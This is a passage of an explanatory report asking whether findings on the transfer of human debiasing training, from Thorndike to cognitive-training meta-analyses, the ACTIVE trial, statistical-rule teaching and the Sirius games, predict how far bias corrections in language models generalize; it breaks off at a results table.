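# Does the Transfer of Debiasing Training in People Predict How Bias-Corrected Language Models Generalize?

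## Debiasing training, transfer, and the question about language models

Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to make a person show a reasoning bias less often. Psychologists have run such training for decades. AI researchers have recently begun doing something similar with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which show many of the same biases. In both fields, the value of a correction depends largely on how far it extends beyond the training material.

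In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in which the solver learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and is told whether each one fits. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two", propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and become more confident in their guess. The actual rule is just that the numbers rise. A teacher can teach the solver to test a guess by proposing a triple that doesn't fit it, such as 1, 2, 3. Suppose the solver learns this habit and now does well on every number puzzle of this kind. Should the same person also get better at a card puzzle with similar logic, at checking a medical diagnosis, at ignoring an inflated asking price, or at reasoning in general?

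Suppose a user asks a language model a multiple-choice question and adds, incorrectly, "I think the answer is B." The remark changes the model's answer from C to B, so its developers train it until the remark makes no difference. Should we expect the trained model to also avoid being misled when the user argues for B at length, when the user's mistake is in a spreadsheet instead of an exam question, or when the prompt contains a different kind of misleading hint?

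### Biases, training and retention

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a standard such as logic, probability or the facts. Because the errors are systematic, they don't cancel out over many judgments as random slips do. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, give the example of policymakers who avoid risk when a plan's outcomes appear as gains and seek risk when the outcomes appear as losses. Wason's solvers show confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. The model errs in response to a misleading cue, text added to a prompt that points to an answer without being evidence for it. Calling both errors biases does not imply that they have similar causes.

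Just telling people that biases exist does little to reduce them, as Korteling and colleagues note, so trainers have turned to practice. One common exercise, "consider the opposite", has people list reasons why their first judgment could be wrong, and some trainers build the practice into video games. The equivalent for a language model is bias correction, which is further training meant to make the model commit a bias less often.

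Transfer is a gain on something the training didn't cover. If the solver of Wason's number task also becomes quicker to question a doctor's first diagnosis, the lesson has transferred. Retention is how much of a gain remains after a delay, for instance whether the solver still tests forbidden triples two months later. A lesson can be retained without transferring, since a person may remember the number trick for years and never use it on anything else.

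An effect size (written g or d) is the difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, so d = 0.5 means that the average trained person scored half a standard deviation above the average untrained one. An active control group does an equally engaging activity, such as playing an ordinary video game, so that expectation and effort cannot explain the difference between it and the trained group.

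Training a language model instead changes its parameters, the very large set of adjustable numbers that turn a text into probabilities for the next word. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair example prompts with the responses they want. Here the prompts would contain "I think the answer is B", and the paired responses would give the correct option. A training program then adjusts the parameters in small steps to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses itself, a scoring rule rates them (say, one point for the correct option and nothing for any other), and the program makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Fine-tuning therefore supplies the whole response, including any reasoning spelled out in the examples, while reinforcement learning with a rule like this one rewards the correct answer regardless of how the model reaches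 it.

### Common elements

Many nineteenth-century educators believed that training transfers broadly. They thought Latin and geometry strengthened the mind roughly as exercise strengthens a muscle, and that a stronger mind would do everything better. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this view in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practised marking every word containing both e and s on a page until they had improved considerably. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other letter pairs, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of random capitals. The practice did not produce a general ability to observe words. Accuracy improved most on the pairs s–p and e–r, on pages laid out like the practice pages, where the reader could reuse the habit of looking for an s or an e.

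A participant, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, and cut the time from 617 to 431 seconds and the errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W.'s time hardly changed, from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and the errors rose from 15 to 50. These samples are tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking individual records too seriously. But they drew a lasting idea from such results, that training on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have elements in common.

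The element that two tasks share can be a habit as well as a letter or a page layout. In a companion experiment, the same researchers had people practise judging the areas of rectangles, and nearly everyone improved less on other shapes than on rectangles. The one exception had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had formed a habit of correcting for it, which worked on triangles as well as rectangles. This was in effect a small piece of debiasing, and it carried over because the correction itself was the shared element.

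The theory's weakness is that it can explain anything after the fact. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training for job performance, points out that reasoning becomes circular if one first observes transfer and then infers which elements must have been identical. How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether learning will transfer. In one experiment the chapter describes, people spent twelve sessions checking sums such as "A + 2 = D?" and became about ten times faster per counting step, but lost nearly all of the gain when the letters changed. In another, bilingual speakers repeated a new sentence in one language until they could say it in about two seconds, and then said it just as fast in the other language, although almost every mouth movement was different. Researchers can avoid the circularity by listing the elements in advance. Singley and Anderson did this in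 1989 for three text-editing programs, using a list of 107 rules, and the number of rules that two programs shared predicted how much learning carried over.

Nobody has a list of the rules involved in confirmation bias, so it is unclear what Wason's puzzle and a medical diagnosis share. It might be a broad habit of asking "what would I see if I were wrong?", in which case training should transfer widely, or a trick with number triples, in which case it should hardly transfer at all. Training may likewise have weakened a language model's general tendency to give whatever answer the prompt favours, or only its reaction to the words "I think the answer is". Performance on the trained task looks the same either way, so tests on other tasks are needed.

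People face the further obstacle of having to notice that the old lesson applies. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, divides the process into recognising that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it, and applying it. Learners don't have to do the recognising themselves when a test is presented as another reasoning puzzle, but they do in a job interview or a clinic.

### What "near" and "far" mean

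Psychologists usually speak of near transfer, to tasks that share much with the trained one, and far transfer, to tasks that share little with it. The trouble is that tasks can differ in many ways at once. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had got nowhere because researchers were comparing apples and oranges. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern what the person learned: how general the skill is, what sort of change the test looks for (speed, accuracy or approach), and how much the person must recall or recognise unaided. The other six concern the contexts of learning and use:

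- knowledge domain, such as number puzzles or medicine
- physical setting
- time elapsed since the learning
- purpose, such as schoolwork or a real decision
- social setting, alone or with others
- modality, such as a written test or a conversation

*Transfer* describes a student who learns genetics in a biology course and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same as in class and only a little time has passed, but the place, purpose and modality have changed. Whether this is near or far transfer depends on the dimension, so Barnett and Ceci considered it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

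Later researchers have kept the words "near" and "far" but applied them to different dimensions. In research on cognitive training, which tries to raise general mental ability through exercises, the words mostly refer to differences in content. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, use the example of the n-back task, in which a person watches a stream of items and reports when the current one matches the item n places earlier. Moving from a 2-back to a 3-back task is near transfer, and moving from a 2-back task to an IQ test is far transfer. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, which pools earlier meta-analyses, likewise count memory tests as near transfer after memory training, and reasoning or language tests as far. Yet *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of training for older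 adults, classes comprehensive tests of working memory as far transfer and reports no known official method for separating near from far.

In sport, the distinction between near and far transfer can depend on the setting instead of the subject matter. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* uses the example of a team that studies video of its games to play better on the field, and calls this far transfer although the subject matter stays the same. Korteling and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts a new set of similar test questions as near transfer and reserves true transfer for behaviour that researchers measure covertly under realistic conditions outside the training. Because of this definition, their review excluded six articles that had assessed only near transfer, and one of the remaining twelve had tested true transfer. A claim that "far transfer does not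 occur" may therefore be about IQ scores or about conduct at work, and evidence for one of these claims does not support the other.

### Five transfer steps

The five-step scale below describes what changed between training and test, which helps in comparing people with models. The ordering is specific to this report and is not an established measure.

| Step | A person taught to seek disconfirming evidence in number puzzles | A model trained to ignore "I think the answer is B" |
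|---|---|---|
| 1. Same bias, new items | Solves a triple puzzle with a new hidden rule | Ignores the same remark on new questions |
| 2. Same bias, new format | Looks for disconfirming cards in a card puzzle | Ignores a user's wrong opinion in an open-ended question |
| 3. Same bias, new domain or an unprompted real decision | Looks for signs against a first diagnosis, at work, with no reminder | Corrects a user's mistaken belief while preparing the user's accounts |
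| 4. A different bias | Is less swayed by an irrelevant first number when estimating a price | Is less swayed by an irrelevant number in the prompt |
| 5. General reasoning ability | Scores higher on an IQ test | Scores higher on reasoning problems that contain no misleading cue |

The steps are not evenly spaced, and a gain could in principle skip one. Step 3 often changes the subject, purpose and setting together, while step 4 may leave all three unchanged. Separating steps 2 and 4 also takes some judgment. Here, a rewording of the user's opinion counts as a new format, and a different kind of cue, such as "most people choose B", counts as a different bias. Someone who sees both as deference to other people's opinions could reasonably group them together.

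This reference also calculates a transfer ratio to measure how much of a gain reaches a given step. The ratio is the bias reduction on an untrained test divided by the reduction on the trained one. If biased answers fall from 40 to 20 percent on the trained cue and from 40 to 35 percent on another, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. The ratio means little when the trained gain is small or the untrained test showed hardly any bias to begin with.

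People forget over time, but a model's parameters change only when someone trains it again, so the closer parallel to human retention is whether a correction survives later training on something else. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) used a design of this type with small neural networks, which learned task A, then task B, and then returned to task A to show how much they had retained.

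### Earlier comparisons of people and machines

Nikolaidis (2018) already compared human and machine transfer in *Training Humans and Machines*. He likened overlearning, where a person's skill becomes so automatic that small changes in the task disrupt it, to overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. Varied practice seems to help against both. He also compared the role of common elements in human transfer to the requirement in machine learning that test data resemble training data, though he acknowledged that human and machine learning have more differences than similarities.

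Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave the same puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. In a typical puzzle, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver must say what "g h" changes to. They then repeated the puzzles in the Greek alphabet, as near transfer, and in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, as far transfer. Adults stayed at about 90 percent correct in all three alphabets, and children at about 65. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 85 percent to 63 in Greek and 48 in symbols. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment also involved no teaching, so it measured how well an existing ability transfers rather than how well a correction does.

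In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five small models on worked mathematics problems and tested each on a category it had not trained on. The training problems shared either the topic of the test problems (probability, for example) or the method of solution (such as counting the same collection in two ways). Each set of problems served as the shared-topic set in some comparisons and the shared-method set in others, so differences in quality between sets could not bias the average. Training on a shared method worked better in all 20 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and in a second experiment with other topics and methods the advantage was 14.3 points. The shared-topic problems were closer in wording to the test problems, so surface resemblance cannot explain the result. In Thorndike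 and Woodworth's terms, the shared element that mattered most was the method.

This is encouraging for teaching models general habits of reasoning, but it comes from mathematics, where a correct method can be written out line by line. Learning to disregard a cue may work differently. Goudarzi and colleagues took their hypothesis partly from research on human experts but cautioned that human categorisation and learning by parameter updates are different processes. Transfer can also do harm. A model that learned to discount every user's suggestion would get it wrong whenever the user was right. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues on theoretical grounds, without new data, that both human experts and AI systems can misapply sound skills to problems that only look familiar.

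None of these comparisons is between debiasing training in people and bias correction in models, and there are three main positions on what such a comparison would find. The first is that gains will be as narrow in models as in people, strong on material that resembles the training and weak soon after. The second is that a model taught a general procedure with varied examples will apply it to new formats, new subjects and real tasks, as well-trained people do. The third is that models learn so differently from people that results from people cannot support either prediction about how far a correction will spread.

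## The case for expecting narrow gains

Debiasing training may produce narrow gains because the skills people learn are often narrow. A chess player improves by learning thousands of positions and the moves that suit them, and little of that knowledge is useful outside chess. Even experts do markedly worse when they move to a neighbouring branch of their own field. If debiasing works the same way, a person trained out of confirmation bias has mostly learned to recognise and correct it in the exercises. That person should do better on similar exercises, and perhaps on the same bias in a new format, but remain as prone to other biases as before.

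Daniel Kahneman, who founded the modern study of biases with Amos Tversky, was pessimistic about training people out of them. The largest body of evidence for this view comes from cognitive training, where researchers have run hundreds of experiments to test whether exercises can raise general mental ability.

### A meta-analysis of meta-analyses

Sala and colleagues combined much of this research in a second-order meta-analysis, which pools other meta-analyses. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results of individual studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which are usually larger. The average still contains some chance error, so two meta-analyses of the same true effect will produce somewhat different results. A second-order meta-analysis tests whether the averages differ more than chance alone would predict. If they do, this suggests that gains are larger for some kinds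 of training or some groups of people. If they don't, a single estimate is enough for all of them.

The analysis covered 332 samples with 21,968 participants and 1,555 effect sizes. Every study had a control group and tested people before and after the training. The analysis counted only test scores, not participants' own reports of improvement. Four of the meta-analyses covered working-memory training (practice at holding and updating information in mind, as in the n-back task) in typically developing children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. Six others covered music lessons, chess lessons, three groupings of video-game studies, and "exergames", which combine physical exercise with mental tasks.

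The table gives the average gain over the control group (g). Memory tests count as near transfer, and tests of other abilities or school subjects count as far transfer.

| | All studies, uncorrected | Corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, working-memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
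| Far transfer, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remained after both corrections, with a gain of 0.49 in typically developing children and 0.14 in adults. Far transfer was small before correction, and either correction alone removed most of it. The ten far-transfer averages also varied less than chance would predict. Sala and colleagues expected a variance of 0.00235 from sampling error and observed 0.00129. For near transfer, sampling error explained only a quarter of the variance before the corrections. These figures show no sign that chess, music or any other programme is an exception that improves general ability.

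Correcting for publication bias involves some judgment. Researchers are less likely to publish null results, especially from small studies, so published small studies tend to show inflated gains. The main method fits a line relating each study's result to its imprecision, then uses it to estimate the result of a perfectly precise study. When that method showed no clear positive effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. They admit that such choices are partly arbitrary. These choices make little difference to the conclusion, because gains in the studies with active control groups averaged only 0.03 or 0.04 before any correction.

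The near-transfer result is also less impressive than it looks, because people who score higher on one memory task after practising another may have learned tricks that work on both, rather than increased their working-memory capacity. Working-memory capacity correlates strongly with reasoning ability, so a real increase in capacity should also raise reasoning scores. Reasoning scores did not improve, and Sala and colleagues concluded that the trainees had probably just become better at a certain type of task. A sceptic about debiasing would say the same of someone who does well on a second set of bias questions.

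Sala and colleagues went further and called the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", which is a stronger claim than their data support. They left out follow-up tests because there were too few, so their result covers only performance straight after training. Some of the averages also rest on little data. For example, only three chess studies had an active control group, and their combined result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.25. With so few precise averages, the comparison between programmes could easily miss a modest real difference.

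### Why the early results looked better

A typical group in these experiments had about 20 people. With groups that small, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and hardly anyone believes that a few weeks of exercises could raise intelligence that much. Detecting a more plausible effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. In a simple comparison of two groups of 20, the observed difference must be at least roughly 0.64 to be statistically significant. So if the true effect is 0.3, any significant gain found in a study this small will be at least twice the real one, and journals have historically preferred to publish significant results.

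Many studies also lacked an active control group, so expectation or effort could have explained a gain. In 2015, Au and colleagues pooled studies of n-back training and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The following year, Dougherty and colleagues found that the gain disappeared in the studies with active control groups.

Even an "active" control group may do too little to make a fair comparison. Gobet and Sala describe a laboratory in Padua that tested one memory programme for older adults in more than ten studies. Nearly all of the studies reported medium to large gains on both near and far measures, but the control participants often only filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another team compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, it found small near transfer and no far transfer.

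Gobet and Sala, whose paper is subtitled *A Field in Search of a Phenomenon*, think there is nothing to explain in the seemingly mixed evidence on cognitive training, which often leads researchers to look for the conditions under which training works. They borrow an illustration from a statistics textbook by Schmidt and Hunter, in which a computer generated the results of 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. All 30 results came from a single true correlation of 0.33, and the organisations' characteristics were assigned at random. The correlations still ran from –0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 were significant. The link also seemed to hold more often in large organisations than in small ones, and a reader could easily think up a theory to explain this difference, even though it arose by chance.

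They apply the same reasoning to the suggestion that training helps some people and not others. If the average effect is zero and some trainees gain, others must lose, and nobody has explained why memory exercises would damage anyone's mind. This argument counts against the idea that many trainees benefit. It is weaker if only a few do, because a gain of 0.3 in one trainee out of twenty would raise the average by only 0.015, which no existing study could detect.

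Many researchers disagree. In 2019, 48 of them argued that programmes differ and should be judged separately, and they asked for more funding. In 2020, Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups, which would undercut the main reason for discounting the early results. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer, even though expectations matter much less for near transfer. Their reply is persuasive on far transfer, but it depends on the active control groups having been a fair comparison, which is doubtful in research on music.

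### Music lessons

Sala and Gobet's separate 2020 meta-analysis of music training covered 54 studies of children. The overall gain was 0.18, but it fell to 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in studies with active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and found that some children in the control groups had practised the sounds of words, then taken the same test on the sounds of words as the music pupils. These studies therefore compared far transfer from music with near transfer from language lessons, so a difference of zero would be a good result for music.

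Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such effect sizes, and the overall gain rose to 0.21. After they also dropped studies without a pre-test and some outliers, the gain was 0.23, and the type of control group no longer made a significant difference. They argued for redoing the second-order analysis, which drew on an earlier version of the music data.

Their criticism of the control groups is right, but the figure of 0.23 isn't conclusive. It still combines active with passive control groups, and the difference between the two may have been non-significant only because there were too few studies. Recent work on other age groups is also inconclusive. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* reports a gain of 0.38 in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, but the nine studies varied widely. In older adults, *Musical Instrument Practice as Sensorimotor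 and Motor–Cognitive Skill Training in Healthy Aging* notes that comparisons with active groups can give more conservative results, and describes a trial in which piano lessons did no better than listening to music.

*Cognitive enrichment through art* describes another favourable analysis of children's lessons, in which Román-Caballero and colleagues looked only at children learning an instrument and found an average gain of 0.26. Literacy, short-term memory and executive functions (the abilities involved in planning and self-control) improved, but general intelligence and mathematics did not. So music is at most a partial exception to the pattern of narrow gains.

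### Twenty years of the ACTIVE trial

The other main challenge comes from the ACTIVE trial, a much larger experiment that recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. It randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to a control group that had no contact with the trainers. One group learned memory strategies, another learned to find the pattern in a series, and a third practised picking out objects shown on a screen for shorter and shorter times. Each training group had up to ten sessions of about an hour. Some of those who completed at least eight were then randomly assigned to booster sessions about one and three years after the start.

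The newest report, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), matched 2,021 of the participants to claims made to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It checked whether those records showed a dementia diagnosis by the end of 2019. The claims also cover people who had dropped out of the study, but they show who received a diagnosis, which isn't quite the same as who had the disease.

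In the control group, 48.7 percent received a diagnosis. The rates in the three training groups were between 43.6 and 44.8 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The one clear reduction was among people who had speed training and were assigned boosters, whose rate of diagnosis was 25 percent below the control group's. Speed training without boosters made no difference. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, featured the 25 percent figure prominently in its statement *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026).

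Other scientists were more cautious in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, a collection of comments for journalists. The statistician Baptiste Leurent pointed out that only people healthy enough to finish most of the sessions could get boosters, while the control group included everyone. Coe and colleagues had also made six such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, which makes a fluke more likely. Rachel Richardson of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, noted that the margin of error ran from a 5 percent reduction to a 41 percent reduction.

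A fairer comparison is between speed trainees who were assigned boosters and equally eligible speed trainees who got none. In that comparison, the reduction was 19 percent, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. The public registration of the analysis didn't mention boosters, which Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight, and one author owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The result is worth testing in another trial, but it is weak evidence that the training prevents or delays dementia.

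Proponents also point to benefits in everyday life. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites studies in which speed training reduced at-fault car collisions by 48 percent, and falls by 31 percent among people at high risk. If the driving result holds up, the theory of common elements could explain it, because drivers also have to notice things quickly at the edge of their vision. The training would have improved a specific skill that driving uses, without increasing general ability. Participants had also discussed during the training sessions how the skill might help with driving.

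ACTIVE researchers Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019) acknowledged in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning. But ten years after training, people in the reasoning and speed groups were still better at the kind of task they had practised.

### From cognitive training to debiasing

This evidence may not fully apply to debiasing, because the two kinds of training have different aims. People practise the n-back task to increase a general capacity, working memory, in the hope that everything depending on it will improve. There is strong evidence that this rarely if ever happens. A debiasing course instead teaches a rule, such as "consider the opposite", which a doctor can apply unchanged to a diagnosis without any increase in working memory.

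The null result belongs at step 5 of the five-step scale, general reasoning ability. It gives good grounds for doubting that debiasing will make people more intelligent, though few trainers promise that. It provides little direct evidence about whether the rule transfers to a new format, a new subject or a different bias (steps 2 to 4), because these studies didn't set out to measure biases and almost none of them taught a rule for avoiding one. The closest result to step 2 in the cognitive-training record is near transfer, which was positive.

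Research on chess lessons is probably the best argument from cognitive training for expecting narrow gains from debiasing. Chess teachers train pupils to look for the opponent's best reply before making a move, which is very close to considering the opposite. If a good habit transferred to other subjects on its own, chess pupils should do better at school, but the average gain was 0.13 across nine studies and 0.05 in the three with active control groups. Still, there are few studies, and chess lessons don't usually tell pupils to use the habit elsewhere or give them practice in doing so, as a debiasing course can.

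Research on brain training is more useful for judging the methods of debiasing studies than for predicting their results. Like the early brain-training studies, debiasing studies can have small groups, control participants who did nothing, and a final test that resembles the exercises. A gain of 0.12 in cognitive training disappeared once researchers accounted for such faults, so a similar gain in an uncontrolled debiasing study is weak evidence.

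### The same expectation for language models

Some AI researchers expect corrections to be just as narrow in models. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace models' cognitive biases to three sources. Models learn from human writing, which contains human errors. Their design also introduces some biases, for example towards information in certain positions. And developers train them on the ratings of people who are themselves biased. A correction that leaves these sources in place might suppress a bias only in the situations its training covered, particularly if supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches surface patterns, as some researchers believe.

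Song and colleagues conclude that even after developers mitigate a bias in one context, it will often "re-emerge when contexts shift". They cite no study for this claim, which would be important evidence for the narrow view if data supported it. The works they cite just before it concern methods of reducing bias, some of which involve no training, such as rewording the prompt, filtering the model's answers and giving the model a different personality. If a bias comes back once a special prompt is removed, that is not evidence about how far a trained correction spreads, because the prompt never changed the model's parameters.

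In a similar passage on moral reasoning in the survey, Song and colleagues call the existing remedies, including fine-tuning, "surface-level and task-specific". They again cite no study for that judgment, although they cite several for a related claim, that training on human ratings often works only superficially. These impressions come from people who have read widely in the field and may well be right, but they are not measurements of transfer.

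Better support comes from another part of the survey, on the "reversal curse". In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on a statement like "A is B" often could not work out that B is A, an inference that people make without effort. The remedies that Song and colleagues list mostly add reversed or reordered versions of the sentences to the training data, so the models learn the second direction from examples instead of inferring it from the first. This learning is narrower than any recorded in people. But the reversal curse concerns the recall of facts, whereas a correction such as "ignore the user's guess" is closer to a habit. The failure also seems to depend on how a model is trained. A later study did not find it in BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Chatbots learn to predict each word only from the words before it.

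## The case that a well-taught correction carries over

Some rules of reasoning apply across subjects. A large sample is a better guide than a small one, whether it consists of coloured sweets, basketball games or visits to a college. In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues argued that people hold such rules in abstract form and that teaching can improve the rules themselves. If so, a person who has learned a rule well should be able to apply it to almost any subject, and many gains limited to the subject taught may simply reflect poor teaching.

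This view revives part of the old belief that studying Latin and geometry improves reasoning in general. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, complained that psychologists had rejected that belief on scant evidence. They studied how graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry affected reasoning about everyday events, and found large effects for psychology and medicine. Their position is compatible with the theory that training transfers to the extent that tasks have common elements, since a shared element can be a rule.

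In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argued that people already have rough intuitive versions of statistical principles but use them mainly when the role of chance is clear. On this account, people make many biased judgments because they don't notice that a rule they already know applies.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

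Many psychologists doubted that people reason with abstract rules. In Wason's card puzzle, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. Yet people had little trouble with the same logic when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a 50-lire stamp. This suggested that people rely on rules tied to familiar material. If so, lessons in one subject should be little help in another.

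Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, put this to the test with the law of large numbers, which states that larger random samples tend to resemble the whole population more closely. In their first experiment, 347 adults and high-school students each joined one of five groups:

- The rule group read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25.
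- The examples group studied three everyday problems, each with an answer that used the law.
- A third group received both lessons, which took about 25 minutes.
- A fourth group read only a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief illustration.
- The last group had no training.

Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems where the law was useful. Five involved obvious randomness, such as slot machines, five involved measurable outcomes, such as athletes' results or car repairs, and five involved personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. In the slot-machine problem, a traveller plays two machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about them. A good answer is that the traveller has seen too few plays to know.

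Without training, people used statistical ideas in 42 percent of their answers. The one-sentence group did so in 44 percent, the examples group in 54, the rule group in 56, and the group with both lessons in 64. The share of statistical answers that were good also rose, from 54 percent in the untrained group to 71 percent in the group with both lessons, so the trained people weren't just repeating a phrase they had heard.

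The most important result for transfer is that the examples group improved about as much on problems about slot machines and college choices as on problems with measurable outcomes, the only kind its three worked examples covered. That is a transfer ratio of roughly 1. In a second experiment, with 166 students, each trained group learned the rule and saw examples from a single domain. The three groups used statistical ideas in 72 to 81 percent of their answers, compared with 53 percent without training, and again showed no particular advantage in the domain of their own examples.

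People who learn to apply a rule this widely might also apply it where it is wrong. Fong and colleagues checked how often people complained that a sample was too small when it was large enough, or when the problem was bias rather than size. Training made no noticeable difference on four of the seven problems. On the other three, the rate was about 16 percent in the trained groups and 10 percent in the untrained ones. Training therefore led to some overuse of the rule, but the increase was small compared with the gains.

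The test made transfer easier than it would be in ordinary life. People took it straight after the lesson, and the booklet told the trained groups that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The one-sentence group shows that a reminder alone does little, but the trained groups may still have needed one to do so well. Fong and colleagues acknowledged that immediate testing and the breadth of their three domains had probably helped. They also avoided problems that almost nobody gets right without training.

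The researchers tested whether people would notice unaided that the rule applied, using a problem about a traveller who has a superb first meal at a restaurant and is usually disappointed on returning. Only 5 percent of students without statistics training mentioned chance as a reason. In a version where the traveller chose dishes by dropping a pencil on an unreadable menu, half did. Among scientists at a research laboratory, 80 percent mentioned chance even without the pencil, but scientists differ from undergraduates in many ways besides knowing more statistics.

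The researchers then ran a fairer test by telephone. They randomly split 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan into two halves, and called one half in the first week of the course and the other in the last. The caller said the survey was about sport, and none of the students suspected a link with the course. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A good answer is that an award-winning season usually includes some luck, which is unlikely to recur. The share of students giving a statistical answer rose from 16 percent at the start of the course to 37 percent at the end. On a similar question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50 to 70 percent. The course made no difference on two other questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

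This is good evidence that the students used a rule unprompted in a new setting, which is close to step 3 on the five-step scale, although nothing depended on their answers. But the effect is much weaker than the laboratory results suggest. After a term of statistics, almost two thirds of the students still explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance.

In a 1991 experiment, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers through examples from either sports or ability testing. They then tested people in the same domain or the other one, either immediately or two weeks later. The immediate test again showed full transfer. People tested after two weeks did as well as those tested immediately in the domain of their examples but significantly worse in the other, though still better than people without training. A test given right after a lesson can therefore exaggerate how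 widely people will apply it later. But the people who did well after the delay seemed to remember the rule more than the details of the examples, as Nisbett's theory would predict.

### A game for intelligence analysts

The best-known modern evidence comes from Sirius, a programme set up by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its aim was to develop "serious games", or games designed to teach, that would reduce the biases common in intelligence analysis. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two of these games. The paper begins with a 2005 report to the US president, which found that analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because it contradicted what they already believed.

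The first experiment covered confirmation bias, bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when the situation is responsible). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or fact one encounters), social projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and overreliance on representativeness. People who rely on representativeness judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, and may ignore how common such cases are.

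In each experiment, people either played a game for about an hour or watched a video for about 30 minutes. The video defined the biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, such as looking for alternative explanations. The game gave the same kinds of advice but first let players make the mistakes themselves. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour, Terry Hughes, and must test hypotheses and judge other characters on limited evidence. Tampere University's *How Video Games Help People Make Better Decisions* describes a question about time spent on Facebook. The game scores an answer as biased if it is close to what Terry suggested earlier instead of the true figure.

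A review followed each of the game's three levels. It defined the biases with examples, showed players how biased their own decisions had been, and gave them practice questions with immediate feedback. The second game adapted to the player, giving up to 16 practice questions to those who kept making errors. The games also taught some formal rules, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

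The researchers recruited volunteers in Pittsburgh. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the online follow-up eight weeks later. In the second, 238 completed the laboratory session and 192 completed the follow-up twelve weeks later. Each person answered a different but equivalent set of questions each time. The table shows the overall reduction in bias from the first test.

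| | Just after training | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46.3% | 34.8% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 1, video | 18.6% | 20.1% (8 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, game | 31.9% | 23.6% (12 weeks) |
| Experiment 2, video | 25.7% | 19.2% (12 weeks) |

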